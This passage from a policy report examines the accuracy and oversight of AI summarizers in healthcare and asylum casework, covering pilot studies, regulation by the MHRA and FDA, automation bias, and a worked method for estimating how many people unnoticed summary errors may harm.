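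*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* describes a Stanford pilot in which software built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new draft summaries every night from August to October 2025. Physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges and sent feedback on 100 drafts. Of these, 25 had omissions, 20 had inaccuracies and 2 had hallucinations. The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 drafts, and thought one was likely to cause moderate harm if nobody edited it.

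These physicians knew their patients, which should have made missing facts easier to notice. But they chose which drafts to rate, and they rated 40 percent of the drafts they had used and only 7 percent of those they had not. Physicians are less likely to use a bad draft, so the true rates are probably higher.

AI may soon write discharge letters for many British patients. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that a tool in use at Chelsea and Westminster's hospitals since August 2025 is due for national rollout. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence that the tool is safe before it is rolled out.

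### Time, burnout and completeness

The evidence that AI scribes save time and reduce stress is stronger than for most AI tools, because researchers have tested scribes in randomized trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties at UCLA Health to use Microsoft's DAX, its competitor Nabla, or no scribe. The trial covered 72,000 consultations, and the trade magazine 24x7 reports that physicians with Nabla spent nearly 10 percent less time on notes than those without a scribe. Physicians with either scribe reported a lower workload, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review.

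A second trial ran for 24 weeks with 66 practitioners. They wrote 71,487 notes, 38 percent of them with AI, according to the medical news site Consultant360. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, reports less exhaustion and disengagement in this trial. At Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 volunteers try two scribes in turn, which is a better way to choose between scribes than to find out whether doctors need one.

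Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study of five US hospitals over more than two years. The study linked scribes to 16 minutes less documentation a day, also about 10 percent. It was not randomized, so the doctors who took up scribes may have differed from those who didn't, but its result is similar to the UCLA trial's. The saving is modest, but it matters to a doctor who finishes notes at home in the evening.

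The effect on burnout is less certain. Doctors know whether they have a scribe and rate their own burnout, so enthusiasm for a new tool could account for some of the improvement. The systematic review rates the evidence as limited, partly because two products dominate it, and its estimates are compatible with a new clinic seeing no benefit. In Stanford's pilot, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale that runs to 4, but the pilot had no control group. The time its physicians spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, but that difference could be due to chance.

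As in the asylum pilots, the time saved depends on how carefully people check the drafts. According to the review of burnout research, the scribes in one randomized trial made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct.

Completeness is the weakest of the three benefits. Raters at Imperial found AI discharge summaries more complete than clinicians', but raters in San Francisco and the Netherlands found them less complete. In the study by Pimenta and colleagues, clinicians omitted less from their notes than GPT-4 did.

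### When a summarizer counts as a medical device

British regulators have changed their position on summaries. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance, prepared with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), that separated transcribing from summarizing. PharmiWeb reports that an AI scribe that also summarized counted as a medical device, and its maker had to register it in Class I, the lowest-risk class. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics, argued to Nolan that summarizing gives the tool a medical purpose because it manipulates the original text instead of passively recording it.

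On 29 July 2026, the MHRA changed which voice products count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe intended only to summarize a consultation is not a medical device. The MHRA reasons that the scribe helps with an administrative task, documenting the consultation. It is not meant to add anything beyond what the doctor and patient discussed, and a clinician can correct the summary before saving it. The same applies to a voice product that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record, or suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud. A product becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself.

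As in the EU's AI Act, classification depends on intended purpose. The guidance includes two scribes that work identically and so would have the same error rates, but only one counts as a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

Under this scheme, a scribe designed to recommend blood tests would be a device. Nine of the scribes in Ontario hallucinated steps such as blood tests in the treatment plan, and a doctor reading the note sees the same blood test whether or not the scribe was designed to recommend it. The MHRA's view is that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", so a scribe that sometimes produces them can stay outside the device rules. The MHRA still expects makers to design their products to prevent such outputs.

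The change has a limited effect, because only devices in Class IIa and above require certification by an outside body. Annie was registered in Class I when it invented a case of diabetes. The main difference is that makers of plain summarizers no longer have legal duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Those duties would help show whether a false diagnosis at one practice was part of a pattern. The July guidance covers voice products, so it does not settle the status of Annie, which works from documents, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a tool that only summarizes documents.

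Hospitals and GP practices now carry more of the responsibility. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires suppliers to meet a clinical safety standard whether or not the product is a medical device, and tells the organizations that use it to audit their notes. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, says users remain responsible for checking any output before relying on it for a patient's care. Boards must make sure staff are trained and know how to report incidents. *AVT* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the body that investigates safety in England's health service has opened an inquiry into scribes.

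The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different test for software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, interprets a 2016 law that exempts such software from the device rules if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion is that the software does not analyze medical images or certain signals. The fourth criterion, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes, is the most relevant to summaries. It requires that the software be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

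The fourth criterion concerns recommendations, which a summary that only condenses a record may not contain, but it would still be a useful test for a hospital to apply. A summary passes if each statement links to its source passage, so that a doctor who doubts a diagnosis of angina can open the original letter and find that the diagnosis was tonsillitis. The Home Office's asylum summaries would have failed because, in the pilots, they had no references to the transcript. But links will not reveal an omission, such as a missing penicillin allergy.

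## Do readers catch the errors?

In experiments that tested whether people notice errors in AI output, they caught some and missed many. This matters because the usual argument for putting summaries in a low risk tier is that a person will notice mistakes. Few of the experiments used summaries, however. Most gave doctors other AI output, such as draft messages or answers to medical questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people check summaries.

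### Automation bias

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. A summary can cause both mistakes. If it wrongly says that the police opened an investigation, a caseworker may repeat the claim in the decision. If it leaves out the applicant's visit to the police, the caseworker may never think about the police.

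Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention. Checking less can even seem sensible to a busy reader. If one summary in a hundred has a serious error and each check takes ten minutes, checking will take nearly 17 hours for every faulty summary. More of that time will seem wasted as the tool gets more accurate.

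Good prose may make errors harder to catch. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. A manager who has read one clear page about an applicant may similarly feel they know the case.

### What reviewers caught

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

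Clinicians did better in a study of actual summaries. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 75 clinician reviews of AI medical summaries. Without help, the clinicians found 50 percent of the omissions, though the researchers call this part of their work preliminary. People probably look harder in a study than at the end of a shift, so the share in daily work may be lower.

Experts can also give up a correct answer because of wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong,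 the physician switched to a wrong answer. Most of the physicians had at least four years' experience after residency.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not change how often the experts made these switches, but it seemed to make the errors larger. Time pressure might matter more for summaries, because checking one against a long file takes more reading than looking at a tissue sample again.

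The most encouraging result is for notes made by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*, a review of research on AI clinical notes. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which a reader will notice even without the recording. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence, so this result may not apply to summaries.

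### Whether omissions are harder to spot

A reader can sometimes spot an invention from the summary alone. For example, the made-up hospital address in the London patient's summary should have made anyone suspicious. But to notice the missing tonsillitis, the reader had to know about it already or open the hospital's letter. *For the record* gives this same reason for why omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

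Yet the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This may be because a patient's message is short, so a physician can easily compare the whole message with the draft. A 50-page asylum interview would be much harder to compare with its summary. Omissions may be no harder to find than invented details when someone reads both texts, but they are almost impossible to find from the summary alone.

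Software has much more trouble detecting omissions than inventions. Fox and colleagues gave language-model judges a consultation transcript and had them separately score two versions of the note, one complete and one with a single fault. When the fault was something added or altered, eight kinds of judge gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the fault was a missing fact, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. Asking the judge whether anything was missing did not help much. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but one such method flagged only 37 percent of the notes with an omission, along with 6 percent of the complete ones.

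Whether readers catch an error also depends on whether they were present for what the summary describes. In a related audit of three commercial scribes, two recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call can see the error immediately, but a doctor who opens the record a year later may not know that the consultation was by telephone, and medical expertise would not reveal it. A manager who reads a summary because they have no time to read the file has the same difficulty spotting errors.

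### What the public does

Members of the public have no duty to check a summary, and many see little need to. The EBU and BBC cite 2025 BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, an article from the broadcasters' association AIB, gives the same finding without the word "completely", which makes it sound much less striking.

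In YouGov's February 2025 survey of 2,001 British adults, *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?*, 42 percent found AI summaries in search results trustworthy and 35 percent did not.

People seem to trust AI less when the question is about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 20 percent of people across all the countries surveyed trusted news from chatbots. Press Gazette gives the UK figure as 6 percent. The surveys are hard to compare because their questions were worded differently, but people may well trust a machine to shorten a text even if they wouldn't trust it to tell them the news. People who use chatbots, and so see the most AI answers, were much more likely to trust news from them (44 percent) than people who don't (17 percent).

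Surveys have also asked how often people open the sources. The table includes results from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) and from a British study by the polling company Ipsos. Reeves (2026) describes the Ipsos study on behalf of a publishers' trade body in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

| Source | Who answered | What they said | Share |
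|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Everyone surveyed in 27 markets | They always or often click from AI to news sources | 4% |
| Press Gazette, on the same survey | People who use chatbots for news | They always or often click through | 42% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People who had seen AI answers in search results | They always or often click the links | 33% |
| Reeves | UK users of ChatGPT | They would click at least one media link | 26% |
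| Reeves | UK users of Google, with an AI summary above the results | They would click at least one source | 34% |

The 4 percent and the 42 percent are compatible because only 9 percent of people in those 27 markets use chatbots for news. The 4 percent is very weak evidence of how carefully those users behave. All of these figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that they may be too high or too low. Publishers lose money when readers don't click, so their trade body has an interest in the Ipsos results.

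Of the chatbot users who click through, 51 percent do so because they want more detail, so a click doesn't necessarily mean that they are checking the answer. But they are more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news, which suggests that some treat the answer with caution.

### How long a check can take

In the Home Office's asylum pilots, summaries shortened a review by 23 minutes, from about 72 to 49. Any extra time a caseworker spends checking the summary reduces that saving, and if the extra checking takes more than 23 minutes, the review takes longer than it would without the tool.

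If a summary makes 20 claims, the caseworker can spend up to 69 seconds checking each before losing the time saved. Finding a passage in 50 pages without a reference will often take longer. If each claim linked to its source passage and took 20 seconds to confirm, checking all 20 would take just under 7 minutes and leave about 16 minutes saved. This would catch invented claims and some distortions, but not omissions.

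Home Office caseworkers must read all the evidence even when they have a summary, so it is unclear how the summaries saved 23 minutes. If a transcript has 50 pages of 250 words and a caseworker reads 240 words a minute, one full reading takes about 52 minutes. That would leave 20 of the 72 minutes spent without a summary for rereading difficult passages. But it is slightly longer than the 49 minutes spent with a summary, even before counting the time to read the summary itself. Many transcripts may be shorter, though, and some people read faster.

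Caseworkers with the tool might therefore have read each transcript once and used the summary to avoid rereading it, which would be a real saving and probably do little harm. Or they might have skimmed the transcript because they had read the summary, and so saved time by weakening the check that is supposed to make the tool safe. The published times fit both explanations. The Home Office could find out which is right by recording how long caseworkers spend on each page of the transcript, with and without a summary.

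If a share *e* of summaries is faulty and readers catch a share *d* of those, then a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all summaries is faulty and goes unnoticed. Specialists judged about 15 percent of the Home Office's live sample unfit for use. If caseworkers caught a third of the unfit summaries, about 10 percent of all summaries would be unfit and unnoticed. If they caught half, it would be about 7.5 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would require catching about 14 out of every 15 unfit summaries, a far higher rate than the doctors achieved with messages or summaries.

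In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI draft of a medical note. An AI scribe would save them writing time only on notes that would otherwise take them longer than that to write.

### Designs that help

**Links to the source.** *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Linking each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from makes checking easier, and caseworkers in the asylum pilots missed having such references.

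In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians sometimes had the right answer before the AI gave them a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The sources may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random and the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, a link could make a distorted sentence more convincing if it leads to a passage with similar words. The link should open enough of the surrounding text to show any qualification that the summary dropped.

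Other kinds of explanation have also helped less than hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Readers may be less swayed by a summary if they read the source first. The best evidence is the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a negative summary changed opinions less when it came after the customer reviews than when it came before them. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research that found people over-rely on an AI's recommendation less when they are asked to decide before seeing it. Deciding first does not protect people completely, since the physicians who switched to wrong answers had written down their own answers beforehand.

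Reading the source first would remove most of the time saved for someone who hoped to skip it. But caseworkers who have to read the transcript anyway can read it before the summary without spending more time. They would lose the quick introduction to the case that many of them liked, but they could still use the summary to refresh their memory before writing the decision.

**Flags on likely errors.** Bedi and colleagues built software that marks sentences in the source that seem important and missing from the summary. With these flags, the clinicians themselves caught 60 percent of omissions, up from 50 percent. Coverage reached 79 percent, but that figure apparently also includes omissions that only the software found. The reviews took no longer than before.

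The flags work best on short documents. The software flagged 29 percent of the sentences in doctor-patient conversations, which averaged 52 sentences, but 66 percent in hospital records, which averaged 359. That is about 236 flagged sentences per record, and checking them all might save a doctor little time over reading the whole record. To flag likely hallucinations, the software marked only 8 to 24 percent of the sentences in the summaries, and it caught 83 to 95 percent of the hallucinations that GPT-5 had identified.

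Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained software to find omissions, using summaries that clinicians had written before language models became common. The software learned which sentences of a record clinicians tend to include, and flagged any that an AI summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital admissions. It found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method based on a language model. Lin did not test whether busy doctors would act on the flags.

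A general warning, such as the one on Apple's news summaries, is easier to add but probably much less useful. It appears on good and bad summaries alike, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

In live use, Home Office caseworkers reported far fewer faulty summaries than specialists found in a small sample. This suggests that a second reader needs to have the job of checking a sample of summaries for errors.

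If a second reader spends 72 minutes on one summary in twenty, that adds an average of 3.6 minutes per case and still leaves a saving of more than 19 of the original 23 minutes. The other nineteen summaries get no second check. The office gains an estimate of the error rate and, if the second reader also looks at the finished decision, some evidence of whether the caseworker noticed the error.

An office can measure what share of errors its own staff catch by planting errors in summaries of closed cases and asking staff to review them in their normal working time. It should plant both omissions and invented details, and count them separately. If staff catch a third of 60 planted errors, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish them from a team that catches nearly all of them.

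## How to rate a summarization use, with a worked example

To estimate how many people a summarizer is likely to harm, an office needs to know how often the tool makes serious errors and what share of those errors staff catch. It also needs to know how many people the summaries concern, and how often an unnoticed error changes what happens to the person concerned. The office has to find these figures itself, because the vendor doesn't know who will read the summaries or what those readers will decide.

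Two published methods help with parts of this. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes rating AI uses under the EU's AI Act with a method from climate change research. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews other methods. The procedure below applies these ideas to summaries.

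### Eight steps

1. Name the reader and the decision. Record who will read the summary, what they will decide with it, and whether they will also read the source. "Internal use" is too vague, because a manager may later use meeting notes in a disciplinary case.
2. Find the legal tier. It sets the minimum duties, and the office's own rating can only add to them.
3. Measure errors on the office's own documents, with a separate sample for each important type. Check some summaries written by staff as well.
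4. Grade each error by what could happen to someone if the reader relied on it, and by whether anyone could undo the damage.
5. Measure how many serious errors reviewers catch, for example by planting some in summaries of closed cases.
6. Count the people exposed. The notes of one meeting may concern a dozen people, and a false entry in a medical record may mislead every doctor who opens it.
7. Find out whether the person described can see the summary and correct it before anyone makes the decision.
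8. Set a threshold for stopping before the results come in, and name someone with the authority to switch the tool off.

An office can save work by considering severity before probability. If the worst plausible error in a parking committee's minutes would waste ten minutes of someone's time, the office can give the tool a low rating after step 2 without measuring anything. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this a "severity-first" approach. They argue that the AI Act implies it, because the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses are based on severe harms, with probability mostly considered later. An office that starts with probability might dismiss a rare error before asking how bad it could be.

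### What the published methods add

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes an organization should achieve, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Novelli and colleagues break risk into four factors. For summaries, the hazard is the tool's errors, and the exposure is the people and rights those errors could affect. Vulnerability is whatever makes some people easier to harm, such as illness or poverty, and the response is any safeguard already in place.

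| Step | Matching outcome from NIST | Matching factor from Novelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reader and decision | Document the users and setting (Map 1.1), and how people use and oversee the output (Map 2.2) | Exposure |
| 2. Legal tier | Understand and document legal requirements (Govern 1.1) | The existing tier, which the method then tests |
| 3. Errors | Measure performance in conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3) | Hazard |
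| 4. Severity | Identify the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (Map 5.1) | Hazard, exposure and vulnerability together |
| 5. Errors caught | Assess how well existing controls work (Measure 1.2) | Response |
| 6. People exposed | Evaluate fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) | Exposure and vulnerability |
| 7. Seeing and correcting | Let affected people report problems and appeal (Measure 3.3) | Response |
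| 8. Stopping | Set a risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and a way to deactivate the system (Manage 2.4) | No direct counterpart |

NIST's main contribution is telling organizations to record the risks they can't measure, keep monitoring after launch and plan for changes to the system. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it either high or low. An office that has never tested its reviewers should therefore write "unknown" for the catch rate rather than assume they catch nearly everything. The framework's weakness is that an office could work through every outcome and still write only "likelihood: low". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, goes further by giving a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's own goals.

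Novelli and colleagues pay more attention to how risks combine. A tool might omit more from interviews held through an interpreter, the applicants might be unable to read the summary, and the office might offer no way to correct it. Each problem might look tolerable on its own row of a form, but together they make it unlikely that anyone will find the missing fact.

Novelli and colleagues also test whether a tier's duties are proportionate. They multiply the burden on the system's purpose by the importance of that purpose, then divide by the importance of the competing right in the case at hand times its general importance. For software that predicts reoffending, their example gives (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, the top of the range of 1 to 4 that they treat as proportionate. If the right's general importance were 2 instead of 4, the result would be 8 and the tier would have to change. Nobody can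 measure these weights, and they accept that no one can fix compulsory values for rights in advance. The formula therefore can't settle whether a tier's burden is justified, though the question is worth asking.

### Ten thousand summaries

All the figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Summaries a year, each about a different person | 10,000 |
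| Summaries with a serious error | 5% |
| Faulty summaries that reviewers catch and correct | 80% |
| Unnoticed errors that change an outcome, in internal meeting notes | 1 in 100 |
| Unnoticed errors that change an outcome, in case files | 1 in 4 |

The expected number of people affected is *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *q*, where *N* is the number of summaries, *e* and *d* are the error rate and catch rate, as before, and *q* is the share of unnoticed errors that change an outcome.

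The tool writes 500 faulty summaries, and reviewers miss 100 of them. Those 100 affect one person if they are meeting notes and 25 if they are case files. The difference comes entirely from *q*. People who attended a meeting can often remember what happened, and little may depend on the notes, while a manager who decides from a case summary may have no other information.

The assumed error and catch rates are fairly optimistic. Home Office specialists judged about 15 percent of a sample of asylum summaries unfit for use, and clinicians reviewing medical summaries found only half of the omissions. The next table varies both rates.

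| Serious errors | Caught | Unnoticed errors | People affected, meeting notes | People affected, case files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| 5% | 40% | 300 | 3 | 75 |
| 15% | 80% | 300 | 3 | 75 |
| 15% | 40% | 900 | 9 | 225 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 100 | 1 | 25 |

Halving the catch rate from 80 to 40 percent triples the harm, because reviewers then miss 60 percent of the errors instead of 20. The last row shows how a better tool might bring no benefit. If the error rate fell by half but reviewers responded by checking less and caught 60 percent of errors instead of 80, just as many errors would go unnoticed.

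If the people described in the summaries could read them and corrected half of the errors that reviewers missed, every figure in the last two columns would halve. For the case files in the first row, that would have the same effect as raising the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent, and it might cost the office less.

These figures should also be compared with a human baseline. If summaries written by staff would have changed 20 outcomes in the same case files, the tool's 25 would add only five. If staff summaries would have changed 30, the tool would reduce the harm, although it might harm different people.

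Novelli and colleagues provide a matrix that turns severity and likelihood into a tier, but the tier depends on whether the office measures likelihood per summary or over a year. In the case-file example, any one summary has a 0.25 percent chance of changing an outcome. This falls in the lowest likelihood band, 0 to 20 percent, so the matrix gives "limited" risk even for harm of the highest severity. Over a year, however, at least one summary is practically certain to change an outcome, and the matrix gives "unacceptable" risk for the same severity.

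Gasiola and colleagues describe the same problem for AI systems in general and recommend estimating risk in more than one way. For a summarizer, the office should report at least the risk to each person and the expected number of people affected in a year.

### The input that matters most

In this example, harm depends most on the share of unnoticed errors that change an outcome. Moving from meeting notes to case files multiplies the harm by 25, while either tripling the error rate or halving the catch rate multiplies it by 3. With other assumptions the error rate could matter more, for instance if one tool made errors in 0.1 percent of summaries and another in 15 percent.

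This share is also probably the input measured least often. Vendors and researchers publish many error rates, and a few experiments have tested how many errors reviewers catch. The Home Office came closest to measuring the effect on outcomes when it compared asylum decisions made with and without summaries, but specialists had already removed the faulty summaries.

The catch rate in daily work is also hard to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops. One difficulty it lists is capturing the feedback loops between people and AI, such as staff checking less as a tool improves. The trade publication ExecutiveGov also highlights the limited research on these loops in its account of the report.

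An office could use closed cases to measure how often faulty summaries change outcomes. It would give some caseworkers a correct summary and others a summary with a planted error that makes the claim look weaker. Both groups would also get the documents they normally see, and then make a decision. The difference between the groups' decisions would show the share of faulty summaries that changed an outcome, (1 − *d*) × *q*, so the office would not need to measure *d* and *q* separately.

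The drawback is that the test can require many decisions. Under the original case-file assumptions, only 5 percent of faulty summaries change an outcome (0.2 × 0.25). If 60 percent of claims succeed with a correct summary, the test would need about 1,500 decisions per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 55 percent. If the catch rate were 40 percent, the success rate would fall to 45 percent, and about 170 decisions per group would be enough. A small office could therefore detect a very serious problem but not a moderate one.

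An office that can't run such a test can use a range instead. If between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 unnoticed errors in case files change an outcome, the original 100 errors would affect 10 to 50 people. If both figures lead to the same rating, the office doesn't need a better estimate.

### When to stop

NIST leaves organizations to decide how much risk to tolerate, within the law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk "acceptable" but gives no figure. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticizes a vaguer duty, proposed while the Act was a draft, to reduce risk "as far as possible". It argues that this could encourage companies to be evasive about how much risk they accept.

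Suppose the office decides that the tool may change at most 10 case-file outcomes a year. The number is arbitrary, but writing it down lets other people dispute it. If 1 in 4 unnoticed errors changes an outcome, at most 40 errors can go unnoticed. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, at most 200 summaries, or 2 percent, can have a serious error. A tool with a 5 percent error rate fails this test unless reviewers catch at least 92 percent of its errors.

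If the office finds a tool that meets the 2 percent limit, it could check 100 random summaries a month and pause the tool if six or more had a serious error. At a true error rate of 2 percent, chance alone would trigger a pause in fewer than 2 percent of months. If the rate rose to 10 percent, perhaps because the vendor had switched to a new model, the first monthly check would have a 94 percent chance of triggering a pause. A rise to 5 percent would take two or three months on average to trigger one.

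### Uncertainty, groups and severe harms

Even careful measurements leave a wide range for the number of people affected. Suppose the 5 percent error rate comes from 15 serious errors in 300 summaries, and the 80 percent catch rate from 48 of 60 planted errors. The 95 percent confidence intervals are then about 3 to 8 percent for the error rate and about 68 to 88 percent for the catch rate. The number of people with case files who are affected ranges from 9, using the favourable ends of both intervals, to 64, using the unfavourable ends. This range still assumes that exactly 1 in 4 unnoticed errors changes an outcome.

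Someone who wants a low tier could choose the favourable end of each range. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that the AI Act leaves room for it by letting companies assess their own systems. A company might even collect little data on purpose, observe no harm, and put the probability at zero. Using the upper limit for the error rate removes the advantage of having little data. An office that checks only 20 summaries and finds no serious error would have to assume that the true rate could be as high as 14 percent.

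Averages can also hide a group that bears most of the harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 case files come from interviews that used an interpreter. The tool makes a serious error in 13 percent of those summaries and in 3 percent of the rest. Reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors in the interpreted cases, where the original words are harder to check, and 80 percent in the others.

| | Interpreted | Other | All |
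|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious errors | 260 | 240 | 500 |
| Unnoticed errors | 156 | 48 | 204 |
| People affected, at 1 in 4 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Risk per person | 1.95% | 0.15% | 0.51% |

The average error rate is still 5 percent, but the number of people affected has doubled. People with interpreted interviews face 13 times the risk of the others. An office that tested its reviewers only on cases without interpreted interviews would measure a catch rate of 80 percent and still calculate that 25 people were affected.

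Different kinds of harm are even harder to combine. The usual formula multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. One of the scales that Novelli and colleagues use counts the gravest harm 16 times as much as the lightest. On such a scale, 25 wrongful refusals of asylum score 400, while a thousand people each waiting a day longer for a letter score 1,000, so the delays look more than twice as bad as the refusals. Counting a refusal as 100 delays would reverse the order, but no measurement can show whether 16 or 100 is right.

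Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity where nobody can put a price on them. For a summarizer, the office can report how many people are affected at each grade of severity, without adding the grades together, so that many trivial errors can't outweigh a few grave ones and many harmless summaries can't hide them.

The most severe grade also needs its own stopping rule. NIST advises organizations to safely stop using a system when severe harm is occurring, until they can manage the risk. An office could pause its tool after one confirmed case in which a faulty summary contributed to a wrongful refusal, even if the monthly sample looked normal. To find such cases, the office would have to keep every summary with its source and compare the two whenever someone wins an appeal.

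## Does the type of task predict harm?

The type of task predicts harm if harm varies more between tasks than between uses of the same task. The possible harm from summarization varies enormously from use to use, but there is little evidence for comparing summarization with other tasks.

### What would count as prediction

Statisticians measure how well the task predicts harm by dividing the variance of the tasks' average harm by the total variance in harm. The result is 0 if knowing the task doesn't help predict harm, and 1 if the task fully determines how much harm a use does. The table gives an example with two tasks and two settings. The figures for summarizing come from the worked example of 10,000 summaries, and those for translating are hypothetical.

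| People harmed per 10,000 documents | Internal meeting notes | Case files |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 1 | 25 |
| Translating | 3 | 35 |

The setting accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the four figures, and the task for about 4 percent. The variance of all four figures is 209. The averages for the two settings are 2 and 30, which have a variance of 196, while the averages for the two tasks are 13 and 19, which have a variance of 9. For a manager assessing a new tool, it is therefore more useful to know what documents the tool will work on than what task it will perform.

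The type of task would predict harm well if one task were far more dangerous in every setting. For example, if translation harmed 200 people per 10,000 translations in both settings, the task would account for 99 percent of the variance.

Nobody seems to have filled in such a table with real measurements. Doing so would require counting the harm from at least two tasks in the same settings. Even for summaries alone, most studies count errors and estimate their potential harm, but don't track what happened to people afterwards.

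Those studies do show how much summaries differ. An error in a parking committee's minutes is a nuisance, while one in an asylum summary could contribute to a wrongful refusal. Error rates can also differ within one setting, as they did when Pimenta's team changed the steps GPT-4 followed to write medical notes. The setting therefore seems a better guide to how bad an error could be than to how many there will be.

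The closest thing to a comparison across tasks is *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, by De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026). They used GPT-5 to pick out 286 workplace incidents from 1,256 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. They could link 214 of these to 93 tasks from a standard catalogue of jobs.

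These are occupational tasks, such as drafting legal documents, and a lawyer drafting one might use AI to summarize, translate or write from scratch. The counts also don't account for how often people use AI for each task. If legal drafting has ten incidents and scheduling has two, drafting may be riskier, or people may use AI for it more often.

Calling all summarization low-risk misses every harmful use, and those are the uses that risk tiers are supposed to find. The label could still be right nearly all the time, because most summaries are probably of minutes, emails and reports, but that is a weak defence of it.

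### What incident records show

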